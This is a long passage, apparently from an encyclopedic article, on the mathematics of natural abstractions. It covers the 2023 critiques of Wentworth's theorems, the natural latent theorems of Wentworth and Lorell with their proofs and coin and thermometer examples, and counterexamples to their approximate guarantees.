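The definition can also count too much information as redundant. If a system consists of unrelated variables and one exact duplicate of each, resampling one variable at a time erases nothing, because each variable's duplicate always restores it. All the information is then redundant, including any amount of trivial detail. Resampling several variables at a time would fix this, but the reviewers knew of no principled way to choose how many.

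Wentworth argued that redundant information includes everything the Telephone Theorem would pick out, however one draws the layers. Resampling one variable changes at most one layer, and the later layers still carry the long-distance summary, so the summary survives. In December 2022 he added a third definition, the smallest latent that makes all the observables independent once it is known. Such a latent, he argued, must also be a function of the redundant information. (Natural latents, the successor to these definitions, combine the independence condition with a simpler version of redundancy.)

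As the reviewers said, it is encouraging that three reasonable guesses about abstraction seem to agree. But the arguments connecting them were only sketches, and the reviewers did not turn them into proofs. Wentworth also told the reviewers that the first theorem in his post on redundant information, which concerned how resampling preserves the pattern of connections between variables, had an incorrect proof sketch and might be false. He had relied on it to show that redundant information leads to exponential families, and by the time of the review he thought there was an 80% chance that this larger claim was also wrong.

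### Nine claims in place of three

The review replaces Wentworth's three claims with nine. Five concern the world and the minds in it, and the other four make up the Redundant Information Hypothesis, which could be wrong even if all minds share their concepts.

| Claim | Support from theorems in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| The universe has good summaries that are much smaller than itself | None, though some version is uncontroversial |
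| Most cognitive systems draw their abstractions from one fairly small stock | None |
| That stock is roughly discrete | None |
| General-purpose systems can learn any abstraction in it | None |
| Humans and machine-learning models both use it | None |
| Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | Suggestive, because other definitions seem to lead to the same place |
| Resampling or smallest latents capture redundancy correctly | Proof sketches only |
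| Most information in the universe is not redundant | None |
| Local interactions, noise and chaos are the reason | Partial: the Telephone Theorem describes what can survive, but not how much is lost |

This breakdown separates the claim that minds already share concepts from the weaker claim that they could learn them. Earlier debates often treated the two claims as one.

The claim that concepts are discrete also needs its own justification. Any patch of a gear is enough to determine the gear's speed and temperature, and so any mathematical combination of the two. Redundancy alone therefore can't explain why speed is a concept and the combination is not. The mathematics of the time defined the redundant information as a whole and had no way to divide it into separate concepts.

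### From "conserved" to "low-dimensional"

The most important gap concerned the size of the summary. Wentworth had written that abstractability, the first claim in his 2021 announcement, was "now basically proven", but added that he had not yet dealt with the summary's dimension. He also cited the Telephone Theorem as showing that distant parts of a large system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary.

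The reviewers answered that the theorem implies nothing about the summary's size. It also holds for a chain in which every player copies the entire message perfectly, and there the summary is as large as the message. Real objects can come close to this. A long novel on a shelf preserves about a million letters for decades almost without error, so the conserved information has about a million parts.

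Wentworth conceded the point in his reply, saying he had been "a bit overexcited" and had made too strong a claim. He had assumed from his intuitions about physics that deterministic constraints would be few in practice, as they are for a gas. In hindsight, he thought other people could not verify this assumption and that it was arguably not true in general. He also basically agreed that theorems were missing for the other claims the reviewers listed, including convergence and discreteness.

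The concession matters because the hypothesis is interesting only if the summaries are small. If the summary of a forest were nearly as detailed as the forest, two learners with limited memory would each have to leave out most of it, and they might leave out different parts. The reviewers still believed, based on intuition and examples, that the universe has small summaries. They advised readers not to count the theorems as significant evidence for most of the nine claims.

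### Distance, encoding and the choice of variables

The theorems were about infinite distances, but people use concepts at finite ones. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. In the example with two coin tosses, a listener three steps from the source still gets 0.2 bits about B and may well want to track it. The reviewers asked whether abstractions come in clearly separate levels or fade smoothly into each other as distance grows, which a theorem about the limit can't settle. Wentworth fully agreed and said he had been working on this for a couple of months. He later added that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts under review.

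He also fully agreed with an objection about encoding. Information theory measures whether one variable determines another, but not how hard it is to compute one from the other. Suppose one AI stores the temperature of a room as an ordinary number and another stores it in a scrambled form that nobody can feasibly reverse. The mutual information between the two is as high as possible, yet an engineer could not use what she found in the second AI. For alignment, two systems must count as sharing an abstraction only if translating between their representations is reasonably easy. Wentworth said he had mainly been working on this problem for the past month.

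The two sides disagreed about the choice of variables. All three definitions start from a system already divided into parts, and the reviewers showed that the division can change the result. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. If the variables are the two positions, each one determines which side both particles are on, so the side is redundant information. A physicist could equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The distance doesn't determine the side, so the side is no longer redundant.

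Wentworth replied that physics supplies a strongly preferred division, because interactions are local. Variables that mix the states of five widely separated patches of space make no sense, and an agent doesn't perceive the world in that form. Each patch can still be described in different ways, but the choice of description doesn't change what information the patch contains. A physicist commenting on the review supported this approach. Researchers who try to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction have the same problem, and several also solve it by appealing to locality in space.

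One reviewer remained doubtful and thought it reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass, even though this combines variables from all over the system. A long series of overlapping local changes can also add up to a non-local change. Wentworth's answer is plausible for raw physical data, but it was informal, and the theory still took the division into variables as given.

### Soares and the missing summary

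Soares had hoped for a theory of this kind. He had questioned Wentworth for many hours, including during a journey of about 36 hours they took together. His review is less complete than the one by Jenner and colleagues, which he considered better overall, but two of its objections go deeper into the mathematics.

The first objection was to the theorem about redundant information, which says that variables far along any sequence become independent of a given quantity once someone knows everything that survives resampling. Soares found a counterexample where the sequence repeated the same variable. Wentworth answered that the variables all had to be different, so the theorem needed infinitely many of them. Soares then found a case where the infinite result was not the limit of the finite ones. He wanted to understand concepts such as "window", and pointed out that there are only finitely many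 windows.

The thermometer example shows why this problem is serious. With 100 thermometers, nearly all the information about the gas survives for longer than anyone could run the procedure, so the idea behind the definition is sound, but the definition still gives zero. A usable version would have to measure how slowly the information disappears or tolerate small errors. Soares thought someone could probably repair the theorem and wanted to see it done.

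His second objection was that the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem assumes what it should explain. The theorem starts from the existence of a small summary and derives the form of the distribution, but Soares wanted to know when and why small summaries exist. Wentworth suggested that it was enough for the long-distance information to be small. Soares replied that this is a separate condition. The Cauchy distribution shows he was right, because its unknown centre is one number but the exact summary of the data grows without limit. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and thanked him for finding it.

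Soares thought Wentworth had good intuitions and was asking the right questions but oversold his technical results. When Wentworth wrote that his theorems showed something about human abstractions, Soares expected to trace the claim back to the mathematics and couldn't. Soares considered a more charitable reading, that Wentworth meant the results only as suggestive, but Wentworth rejected it when he saw a draft.

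Soares was less hopeful than Wentworth. He guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would include a great many natural abstractions, and that which of them a mind uses would depend heavily on its design, training and goals.

### Method, experiments and usefulness

Jenner and colleagues also criticized how Wentworth worked. He published intuitive arguments and proof sketches, and in one post he said he was hoping a mathematician would tidy up the details later. About 18 months after the Telephone Theorem and the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem appeared, nobody had done so, and the reviewers wrote the first full proofs themselves. They argued that vague claims are hard to refute because a critic has to disprove every possible reading, while a single counterexample can refute a precise claim. They also wanted more engagement with existing research, especially on whether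 separately trained neural networks learn the same features.

Wentworth replied that formality is useful only once the concepts are right. He had expected finite approximations to replace the infinite limits, so polishing the proofs for the limits would have been wasted effort. He said academic incentives favour work that is easy to defend over work that finds the truth quickly. He accepted part of the criticism and said it is hard to be both precise and readable.

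He has a good point about wasted effort, and the reviewers also recommended working on the conceptual problems before formalizing the old results further. But the work up to 2023 suggests that he should have been more precise. The faulty theorem about resampling supported a larger claim that he later thought was probably false, and his mistake about dimension came from treating an intuition as part of a proof. Stating the results carefully would probably have exposed both problems earlier, even with the old definitions.

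The lack of experiments worried the reviewers more, since Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical. In April, September and December 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon, but by March 2023 no major test had appeared. He replied that he ran experiments to find the right answer rather than to persuade others, and that he had made some fairly simple checks on image networks the previous summer. He also thought that the details he was still unsure about were the ones where it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing. That may be a good reason to wait, but others can't use his unpublished results to judge the hypothesis.

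The reviewers proposed a test that could be run with the existing definitions on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. A program would search for the smallest variable that makes the pixels independent of one another, and researchers would check whether it corresponds to the digit and the style of handwriting. They could also resample an image pixel by pixel and see whether a six remains a six. The reviewers listed several problems with their proposal, including that the quantities involved are difficult to compute and that the variable might hold the right information in an unreadable form.

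The disagreement about the theory's value for alignment was milder. The reviewers thought abstractions mattered but doubted that a complete theory had to come first, since people do a lot of useful probability without measure theory, its formal foundation. Wentworth said that people see the need for the theory only after repeatedly failing to solve the problems without it.

Wentworth and the reviewers also disagreed about interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. The reviewers believed that researchers can learn what a network's internal parts mean by tracing how it computes them from inputs that people already understand. Wentworth objected that researchers already have the inputs and the complete calculation for every network, so if those were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. He thought the approach had worked only for small, simple parts, such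 as those that detect edges in images. The reviewer who answered him agreed about those limits but was unsure how a theory of abstraction would overcome them.

The same reviewer found that they agreed on a lot. One of the three later still stood by the critiques but regretted not making the main disagreement clearer. The reviewer thought Wentworth's writing was far more optimistic about the state of the theory than the results justified.

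In *The Lightcone Theorem* (May 2023), Wentworth wrote that the Telephone Theorem had been his main basis for the mathematics of abstraction for about a year and a half, and he proposed a new theorem to replace it.

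## The natural latent theorems

Everyday concepts are approximate and involve finitely many things, but the definitions that critics reviewed in 2023 handled neither fact well. In December 2023, Wentworth and Lorell published a replacement, *Natural Latents: The Math*. Its two conditions can hold approximately, and its theorems give the resulting error in bits. Wentworth and Lorell revised the theory several times, and the version in their September 2025 paper is the simplest.

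Wentworth originally asked what information survives over a long distance. The paper instead addresses when one agent can be certain that its concept is a function of another agent's concepts, whatever those turn out to be.

### Two agents who make the same predictions

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of a box of gas. X1 is the detailed state of the gas at the left end, and X2 is the detailed state at the right end. They give the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2 but explain the connection between the two ends differently. Alice's latent, A, is the temperature, while Bob's latent, B, might be a complete record of every molecule in the middle of the box. This is a simple case of Quine's difficulty, because no measurement of the two ends can reveal which model an agent has.

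Alice wants to know that H(A | B) = 0, meaning that anyone who has the value of B can work out the value of A. She wants this to hold for every latent B that Bob might use, provided B accounts for all the dependence between X1 and X2.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent is a mediator if X1 and X2 are independent given the latent. For example, a die's bias mediates between two sets of its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one set from the other.

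A latent is a redund if either X1 or X2 alone is enough to work it out. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, X1 and X2 are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, and the redund is the bicycle's colour.

Both conditions are easy to meet separately. X1 is a mediator, since someone who already knows X1 can't learn anything more about X2 from it. A constant is a redund, because its value is known without looking at any observable. A natural latent must be both a mediator, which has to include everything the observables share, even partially, and a redund, which can include only what they share completely.

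The theory has two kinds of natural latent, and they differ in how strictly they treat redundancy. For a latent L, the errors are:

- Mediation error, for both kinds: I(X1; X2 | L).
- Redundancy errors of a deterministic natural latent: H(L | X1) and H(L | X2).
- Redundancy errors of a stochastic natural latent: I(L; X2 | X1) and I(L; X1 | X2).

H(L | X1) is the uncertainty about L that remains once X1 is known, and I(L; X2 | X1) is the part of that uncertainty that learning X2 would remove. I(L; X2 | X1) therefore can't exceed H(L | X1), so every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with errors no larger.

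A commenter on the 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave an example. Suppose a bathroom is equally likely to be at any of 16 whole-degree temperatures. At the 8 lowest, the mirror fogs up and a person in front of it gets goose pimples. The temperature is a mediator, and once we know whether the mirror is fogged, the person's skin gives no further information about the temperature, so the stochastic errors are zero. But 8 temperatures are still possible, so the deterministic errors are 3 bits each. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one. Merging the temperatures into "cold" and "warm" gives a variable that is both. A similar merging always works when the conditions hold exactly, but the approximate case proved much harder to settle.

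In the two-thermometer example from the first section, the state of the gas, T, is a bad candidate for a natural latent. It exactly mediates between the readings X1 and X2, but H(T | X1) is 0.47 bits, and even the stochastic error I(T; X2 | X1) is 0.21 bits, which is a lot for a variable with only 1 bit of entropy. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about two flips of a coin with unknown bias, which have no good natural latent because one flip is far too little data to identify the bias.

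More data fixes the problem. If X1 and X2 are batches of 25 thermometer readings each, H(T | X1) falls below a millionth of a bit. So 50 thermometers are enough, whereas Wentworth's 2022 definition required infinitely many.

### A mediator determines a redund

The central theorem is about any mediator L and any redund R over the same observables. It can be pictured as a pipe. Information can pass between X1 and X2 only through L, and R is present at both ends, so R must have gone through the pipe. In bits,

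H(R | L) ≤ I(X1; X2 | L) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2).

The proof takes five lines:

1. H(R | L) = I(R; X1 | L) + H(R | L, X1). The uncertainty about R consists of a part that X1 removes and a part that it leaves.
2. H(R | L, X1) ≤ H(R | X1). Knowing L as well can't increase the average uncertainty.
3. I(R; X1 | L) ≤ I(R, X2; X1 | L). R and X2 together carry at least as much information about X1 as R does alone.
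4. I(R, X2; X1 | L) = I(X1; X2 | L) + I(R; X1 | L, X2). The information from the pair is the information from X2 plus whatever R adds to it.
5. I(R; X1 | L, X2) ≤ H(R | L, X2) ≤ H(R | X2). X1 can't remove more uncertainty about R than there is.

Line 2 bounds the second term of line 1, and lines 3 to 5 bound the first. If all three errors are zero, H(R | L) is also zero, so L determines R completely.

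A reader posted a proof of this kind, using entropy, as an exercise. Wentworth and Lorell's proof uses diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. The error of a diagram is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the one the diagram describes. They start with the mediation diagram, X1 ← L → X2. A lemma lets them attach a copy of R as a child of X1, which adds H(R | X1) bits of error, and another as a child of X2, which adds H(R | X2) bits. The two copies of R are then independent given L, which is possible only if L determines R. The entropy proof is shorter, but the diagrams make it easier to work directly with causal structures.

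A bound in bits also limits how often a guess will be wrong. Someone who knows L and always guesses the most likely value of R will be right with probability at least 2^(−H(R | L)). For example, if H(R | L) is 0.1 bits, the guess is right at least 93% of the time.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

Most of the remaining results come from putting a natural latent N into this inequality. N is a redund, so any mediator M determines it:

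H(N | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(N | X1) + H(N | X2).

Wentworth and Lorell call this minimality. N contains only information that every other mediator also contains. In the box of gas, the record of all the molecules between the two ends is a mediator, so it must determine the temperature.

N is also a mediator, so it determines any redund R:

H(R | N) ≤ I(X1; X2 | N) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2).

This property is called maximality. For example, whether the gas is above 50 °C is a redund, because it can be worked out from either end of the gas (except when the temperature is extremely close to 50 °C), and the temperature determines it.

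Uniqueness follows from using the inequality twice. If N and N′ are both natural latents over the same observables, then each determines the other, so they are the same variable under different labels, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If their errors are all at most ε, each has at most 3ε bits of entropy given the other.

Uniqueness gives some support to Wentworth's earlier idea that natural abstractions are discrete, since a given pair of observables can't have a continuum of very different natural latents. But uniqueness doesn't divide a natural latent into separate concepts, so it still can't explain why a gear's speed is a concept but a mixture of its speed and temperature is not.

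### The weaker guarantee for stochastic latents

The 2023 version of the theory used only stochastic natural latents, and its main theorem needed a third condition. To see why, let X1, X2 and L be independent fair coin tosses, and let R record whether X1 and L came up the same. X1 and X2 are independent given L, so L is a mediator. R by itself carries no information about X1 or X2, so it meets the stochastic redundancy condition with zero error. But L and R together determine X1. R therefore adds one bit of information about the observables to what L provides, and without the third condition the theorem's conclusion fails.

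The third condition rules out such cases by requiring L and R to be independent given the observables. With it, nearly the same steps work. The information that R adds to L splits into two terms:

I(R; X1, X2 | L) = I(R; X1 | L) + I(R; X2 | L, X1).

Because L and R have no connection except through the observables, the last term is at most I(R; X2 | X1). Lines 3 and 4 of the earlier proof and the same condition limit the other term to I(X1; X2 | L) + I(R; X1 | X2). The result is

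I(R; X1, X2 | L) ≤ I(X1; X2 | L) + I(R; X1 | X2) + I(R; X2 | X1).

An agent can always meet the condition by resampling R from its distribution given the observables, using fresh randomness. The new variable has the same relationship to X1 and X2 as R did, but it is related to L only through them.

The conclusion is weaker than in the deterministic case. L contains all the information R has about the observables, but R can also contain noise that L need not determine. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with 1,000 flips of a biased coin. The bias is a natural latent over the flips, and so is the bias together with the amount of rain in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. Both latents contain the same information about the flips, but the bias doesn't determine the rainfall.

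In June 2024 Wentworth and Lorell added a proof that two stochastic natural latents approximately determine each other if the observables approximately determine both. A March 2025 version of the paper still used stochastic latents. It guaranteed only that Alice's latent is a "stochastic function" of Bob's, meaning a function of his latent plus irrelevant noise, and only after she had resampled hers. They later judged that version mediocre, mainly because this caveat applied to everything in it. The September version requires determinism from the start, so it no longer needs the third condition.

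### The translatability theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X1 and X2, and that A and B are both mediators. Then Alice is guaranteed that A is a function of B, whichever mediator Bob uses, if and only if A is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows from minimality, with B as the other mediator. For the "only if" half, suppose Bob just remembers the left end of the gas in full, so that B = X1. X1 is a mediator, so Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, and A must be a function of X1. Bob might instead remember only the right end, so A must also be a function of X2. These are the two redundancy conditions, and A is a mediator by assumption, so A is a natural latent.

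The argument also works approximately. If Alice wants H(A | B) to be at most δ bits for every mediator B, her redundancy errors can't be larger than δ, because X1 and X2 are themselves mediators.

One reader noted that the "only if" half depends on the assumption that A is a mediator. Without that assumption, Alice could choose a constant, which is a function of anything Bob might have but is useless as a concept.

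The guarantee is also one-way. If Bob remembers every molecule at the left end, he can work out Alice's temperature, but she can't reconstruct his molecules from it. Translation works in both directions only if both use natural latents.

This is the strongest formal result on the hypothesis up to 2025, but its scope is easy to overestimate. B is a single variable containing everything in Bob's model that explains the dependence between the two ends. The theorem guarantees that B as a whole determines Alice's temperature, but not that any single part of Bob's model is a temperature variable. Wentworth's imaginary simulation of a forest, which contains every tree but no "tree" variable, would satisfy the theorem. The function from B to A could also be extremely hard to compute, so the reviewers' objection about encoding still applies.

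So the theorem formalizes translatability, not convergence. Wentworth and Lorell say convergence was not the paper's main focus, but they give two informal reasons to expect it. A system that predicts one observable from another through a narrow internal channel will tend to pass along the smallest mediator. A system that has to keep working when any one input is unreliable will tend to rely on information present in all of them, and the natural latent is the largest piece of such information. Both reasons are plausible, but how strongly they apply to a particular brain or network is an empirical question.

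### Two batches of coin flips

The paper works through one numerical example. Carol has a coin and considers every bias, from never landing heads to always landing heads, equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. X1 and X2 are the two batches, the mediator L is the bias, and the redund R is the median of the first batch.

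The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is exactly 0. Carol computed R from X1, so H(R | X1) is also 0. The only error is H(R | X2), because the two medians can differ when the bias is close to one half. A short program that sums over all 1,001 × 1,001 combinations of head counts gives 0.058 bits. A rough estimate agrees with this. A batch of 1,000 flips measures the bias to within roughly 0.03 either way, and about 6% of the possible biases are that close to one half. For those, the median is uncertain by about 1 bit, which makes the average error about 0.06 bits.

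Wentworth and Lorell count the larger redundancy error twice, once for each observable, and conclude that H(R | L) is at most about 0.12 bits. The inequality above keeps the two errors separate and gives 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits, an improvement they leave as an exercise. The true value of H(R | L) is about 0.041 bits. The 0.12-bit bound is loose but still useful, since it guarantees that someone who knows the bias can name the median correctly 92% of the time, compared with an actual rate of almost 99%.

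The median is a redund but not a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 2.9 of those bits remain once the median is known. Carol can learn from the median which side the coin favours, but not by how much.

The bias is a better candidate, and Wentworth and Lorell use the bias of a die as an intuitive example of an approximate natural latent. But its errors are larger than one might expect. Someone who knows the coin's bias is uncertain about the number of heads in the second batch only because the flips are random. Someone who has seen only the first batch is also uncertain about the bias, which doubles the variance. Doubling the variance of a bell curve adds half a bit of entropy, so the stochastic redundancy error of the bias is about 0.5 bits.

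Longer batches don't reduce this error, because the second batch is always as informative as the first. But the information that each batch carries about the bias grows from about 4.4 bits with 1,000 flips to 9.4 bits with a million, so the error, which is in the last digits of the bias, becomes a smaller fraction of the total. For the temperature of a litre of gas, the error is also about half a bit, but each end of the box carries some 30 bits about the temperature. The gas is a good example of a natural latent because its errors are small relative to this information, not because they are close to zero.

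Rounding the bias to fewer digits makes it easier to recover from either batch, which lowers the redundancy errors. But the batches then share information that the rounded number lacks, which raises the mediation error.

The exact number of heads in all 2,000 flips fails badly as a natural latent, because anyone who knows it and the first batch can calculate the number of heads in the second by subtraction. Knowing the total therefore makes the batches *more* dependent, raising the information they share from 3.9 to about 5.1 bits. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to be of this type. The small uncertainty in the bias is essential because it hides the details of individual flips.

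### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions only about X1 and X2. They can disagree about everything else, and Bob can know much more about the rest of the world. But their predictions about X1 and X2 must match very closely, because even small differences can sometimes invalidate the guarantee.

They also have to agree on how to divide the world into X1 and X2. The observables will often be separate in space or time, but the mathematics doesn't require this. The 2023 reviewers objected that the choice of variables can change which information is redundant, and the new theory still has this problem.

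The division also affects the size of the errors. Suppose the observables are 1,000 single rolls of a die. No single roll reveals the bias, so the bias is not even approximately a deterministic natural latent over them. With many observables, the stochastic theory requires only that dropping any one of them loses almost no information about the latent. The bias meets this condition, but the bound on the error grows with the number of observables. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other, which usually gives much tighter bounds.

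The last assumption is that each agent's latents explain *all* the dependence between the observables under that agent's own model, so nobody needs to know the true causes. But everyday concepts rarely explain all the dependence. The left and right halves of a tree share a species, an age, a history of droughts and perhaps a disease, so someone who knows only that the object is a tree can still learn a great deal about one half from the other. The concept "tree" is therefore not a mediator. It may be a redund, in which case, by the theorem, it is determined by any mediator, such as everything Bob knows about the tree.

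This helps with translation, but it doesn't make the concept easy to find. A reader who reviewed *Natural Latents: The Math* suggested that an agent with plenty of computing power might drop the concept "tree" in favour of a complete classification of types of tree. The information would still be there and the theorems would still hold, but an engineer might have to work to find "tree". The reader also noted that it was unknown which environments and agents produce many natural latents.

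### When an exact natural latent exists

An exact natural latent has to be a function of each observable alone, so there must be functions f1 and f2 for which

f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1.

This is a deterministic constraint, like the conserved quantities in the Telephone Theorem. The observables must also be independent given its value. These two requirements are necessary and sufficient for an exact natural latent.

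In a simple example, someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. If it lands heads, X1 and X2 are each 1 or 2, chosen separately at random. If it lands tails, each is 3 or 4, chosen the same way.

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X1 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The probabilities form two blocks, and the natural latent is the block's label, "low" or "high". Either number determines the label, and within a block the numbers are independent.

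An exact natural latent requires some combinations to have zero probability, unless X1 and X2 are independent, in which case a constant is a natural latent. If every combination had even a tiny probability, neither number would determine the block with certainty. In real measurements, every combination nearly always has some chance of occurring, so almost all the useful cases are approximate.

### Gács, Körner and Wyner

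Information theorists had studied both conditions long before. In the 1970s, they proposed two ways to measure what a pair of variables has in common:

- Péter Gács and János Körner's common information is the entropy of the largest variable that is a function of X1 and also a function of X2. In the paper's terms, it is the size of the largest exact redund.
- Aaron Wyner's common information is the smallest possible value of I(X1, X2; L) for a variable L that makes X1 and X2 independent. It measures how much the cheapest exact mediator has to carry about the pair.

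Gács and Körner's measure is never larger than the mutual information, and Wyner's is never smaller. For three of the examples above, the values in bits are:

| Observables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thermometer readings | 0 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Two batches of 25 readings | 0 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| The two numbers in the block example | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an exact natural latent exists, all three measures equal the entropy of its deterministic version, as in the last row. Conversely, if the largest redund accounts for all the mutual information, X1 and X2 are independent given that redund, so it is also a mediator. An exact natural latent therefore exists exactly when the two measures of common information agree.

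The middle row shows why the tolerance for error matters. Each batch almost certainly reveals whether the gas is hot or cold, but any combination of readings is possible, so no variable other than a constant can be computed exactly from each batch alone. Gács and Körner's measure is therefore zero, even though the batches share one bit of information for practical purposes. With natural latents, the state of the gas counts as shared, with an error below a millionth of a bit.

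Another difference is what "smallest" means. By Wyner's measure, the smallest mediator is the one that carries the fewest bits about the observables. A forum post, *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, defines a minimal mediator as one that every other mediator approximately determines, which is a much stronger condition. For two thermometer readings, the state of the gas is the smallest mediator by Wyner's measure. But the reading X1 is also a mediator, and it leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the state. So this example has a smallest mediator in bits, but no mediator that Alice could be sure of finding in Bob's model.

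Researchers already use a relative of Wyner's measure to infer cause and effect. *Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference* (2018) uses "common entropy", a lower limit on the entropy of any set of variables that makes a given pair independent. A program inferring cause and effect from a small sample can reject a proposed set whose entropy is below this limit.

The ingredients of the natural latent theorems are therefore old. The central inequality needs only standard facts about entropy, and Gács, Körner and Wyner had already measured how much two variables have in common. Wentworth and Lorell's main new contribution was to ask which variable an agent should use if all she knows about another agent's concepts is that they explain the same data, and to prove that only a natural latent is safe.

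## Counterexamples to the approximate guarantees

The translatability theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. Real learners never agree that closely. One reader of their paper pointed out that a version for nearly equal predictions would be powerful, because a translation between an AI's concepts and people's would have to exist wherever the AI predicted only slightly better than people.

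A small KL divergence between two agents' predictions does not guarantee that their natural latents contain almost the same information. Wentworth and Lorell had already published a counterexample in June 2024, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

### A channel that may be broken

A communication channel carries a million bits at a time. X1 is the input and X2 is the output. The example starts from two simple distributions:

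- P0, the working channel: X1 is random and X2 is an exact copy of it.
- Q0, the broken channel: X1 and X2 are both random and have nothing to do with each other.

Alice is almost sure that the channel works, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ (about one in 10¹⁵) to its being broken. Bob is almost sure that it is broken, and gives the same tiny probability to its working. Their predictions are therefore

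P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) · P0 + 2⁻⁵⁰ · Q0 for Alice, and

Q = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) · Q0 + 2⁻⁵⁰ · P0 for Bob.

The counterexample then takes four steps:

1. The KL divergence between P and Q is about 50 bits in either direction. Alice expects the two strings to match, and Bob gives each matching pair a probability about 2⁵⁰ times smaller than she does.
2. For Alice, X1 itself is an approximate natural latent. It mediates exactly, and X2 reveals it unless the channel is broken, in which case all million bits remain uncertain. The redundancy error is therefore about 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰ bits, less than a billionth of a bit.
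3. For Bob, a constant is an approximate natural latent. Its redundancy errors are zero, and its mediation error is the information that the two strings share according to him, which is also less than a billionth of a bit.
4. Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none, so his can't determine hers.

With strings of N bits and a mixing probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the errors are about N/2ᴹ bits and the divergence is about M bits. Raising M from 50 to 60 allows strings a thousand times longer with the same errors. The gap between the latents can therefore grow exponentially with the divergence.

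The numbers stay small because each is an average. Alice would lose a million bits if the channel were broken, but she multiplies that loss by 2⁻⁵⁰. The divergence is limited instead by the probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ that Bob gives the working channel, which keeps his penalty for being wrong about it to 50 bits, however long the strings are. If he had ruled out a working channel completely, the penalty would have been about a million bits.

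*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (June 2026) compares this with how slight noise leaves two variables with no exactly shared information. Allowing small errors solved the noise problem for the batches of thermometer readings, but it doesn't help Alice and Bob, because their latents are very different even though both have negligible errors.

### Is 50 bits a small difference?

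Fifty bits is small compared with two million bits of data, but Alice is almost certain that the strings will match and Bob is almost certain that they won't, so a single transmission would settle the question. Wentworth and Lorell conceded that P and Q are intuitively very different. They considered another measure of closeness, but wanted to keep KL divergence because it fits the information theory and thermodynamics they hoped to use later.

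Real learners can easily be 50 bits apart. Two language models that differ by an average of 0.05 bits per word differ by 50 bits over a thousand words. That total would usually come from many small disagreements rather than one large one, but we can't tell which from the total alone.

Some commenters doubted that the result was a problem. One imagined a short paper reporting an experiment that decides between two rival theories of how to predict brain activity. Researchers who read it should change their concepts a great deal, although the paper contains few bits compared with a brain. They might even do so after reading only the abstract and the authors' names, so the number of bits they receive is a poor guide to how far their concepts should move. Another commenter expected sudden changes like these, as in phase transitions, but hoped they would be rare.

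A third commenter replied that natural latents were partly meant to identify which concept someone is referring to. Observables are easiest for two minds to share because they are out in the world, whereas each agent's probabilities are internal and may be too complicated to work with. In the example, the same observables and a low divergence still don't determine the concept. The defender answered that Alice and Bob believe they live in very different worlds, and that slightly different training sets probably wouldn't produce such a pair.

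The defender is right that Bob's concepts should change when he sees two strings match, but this is a point about how Bob should reason, and it doesn't restore the guarantee. An engineer who knows only that her predictions diverge from an AI's by 50 bits can't tell whether she and the AI share a concept.

Another suggestion was that realistic agents would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis about the channel, along with a probability for each hypothesis. A single variable L can do this if it equals the string when X1 and X2 match and the word "broken" when they don't. L is an approximate natural latent for both agents, with errors of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits, because either string determines L except for whether the channel works. For Alice, L is nearly always a million-bit string, and for Bob it is nearly always "broken". So the two can share a concept, but the definition of a natural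 latent doesn't require them to choose it.

Wentworth and Lorell found a similar latent by resampling each observable from the other. Alice's and Bob's versions still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observables. In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell added a bound for any two distributions, proportional to their divergence times the number of observables. They called it mediocre because it is weak when there are many observables.

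### Latents that survive a change of mixture

The variable L stays natural to within one bit for any mixture of the working and broken channels. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, a post from August 2024, is about latents with this kind of stability. Its original motivation was the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same property as the redness of a car.

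The theorem concerns a mixture of distributions P1, …, Pk over the same observables, with weights α1, …, αk. The latent is a fixed rule for assigning a value to each observation. If the latent is natural over the mixture to within ε, and stays natural as the weights change, it is natural over each Pj to within ε/αj.

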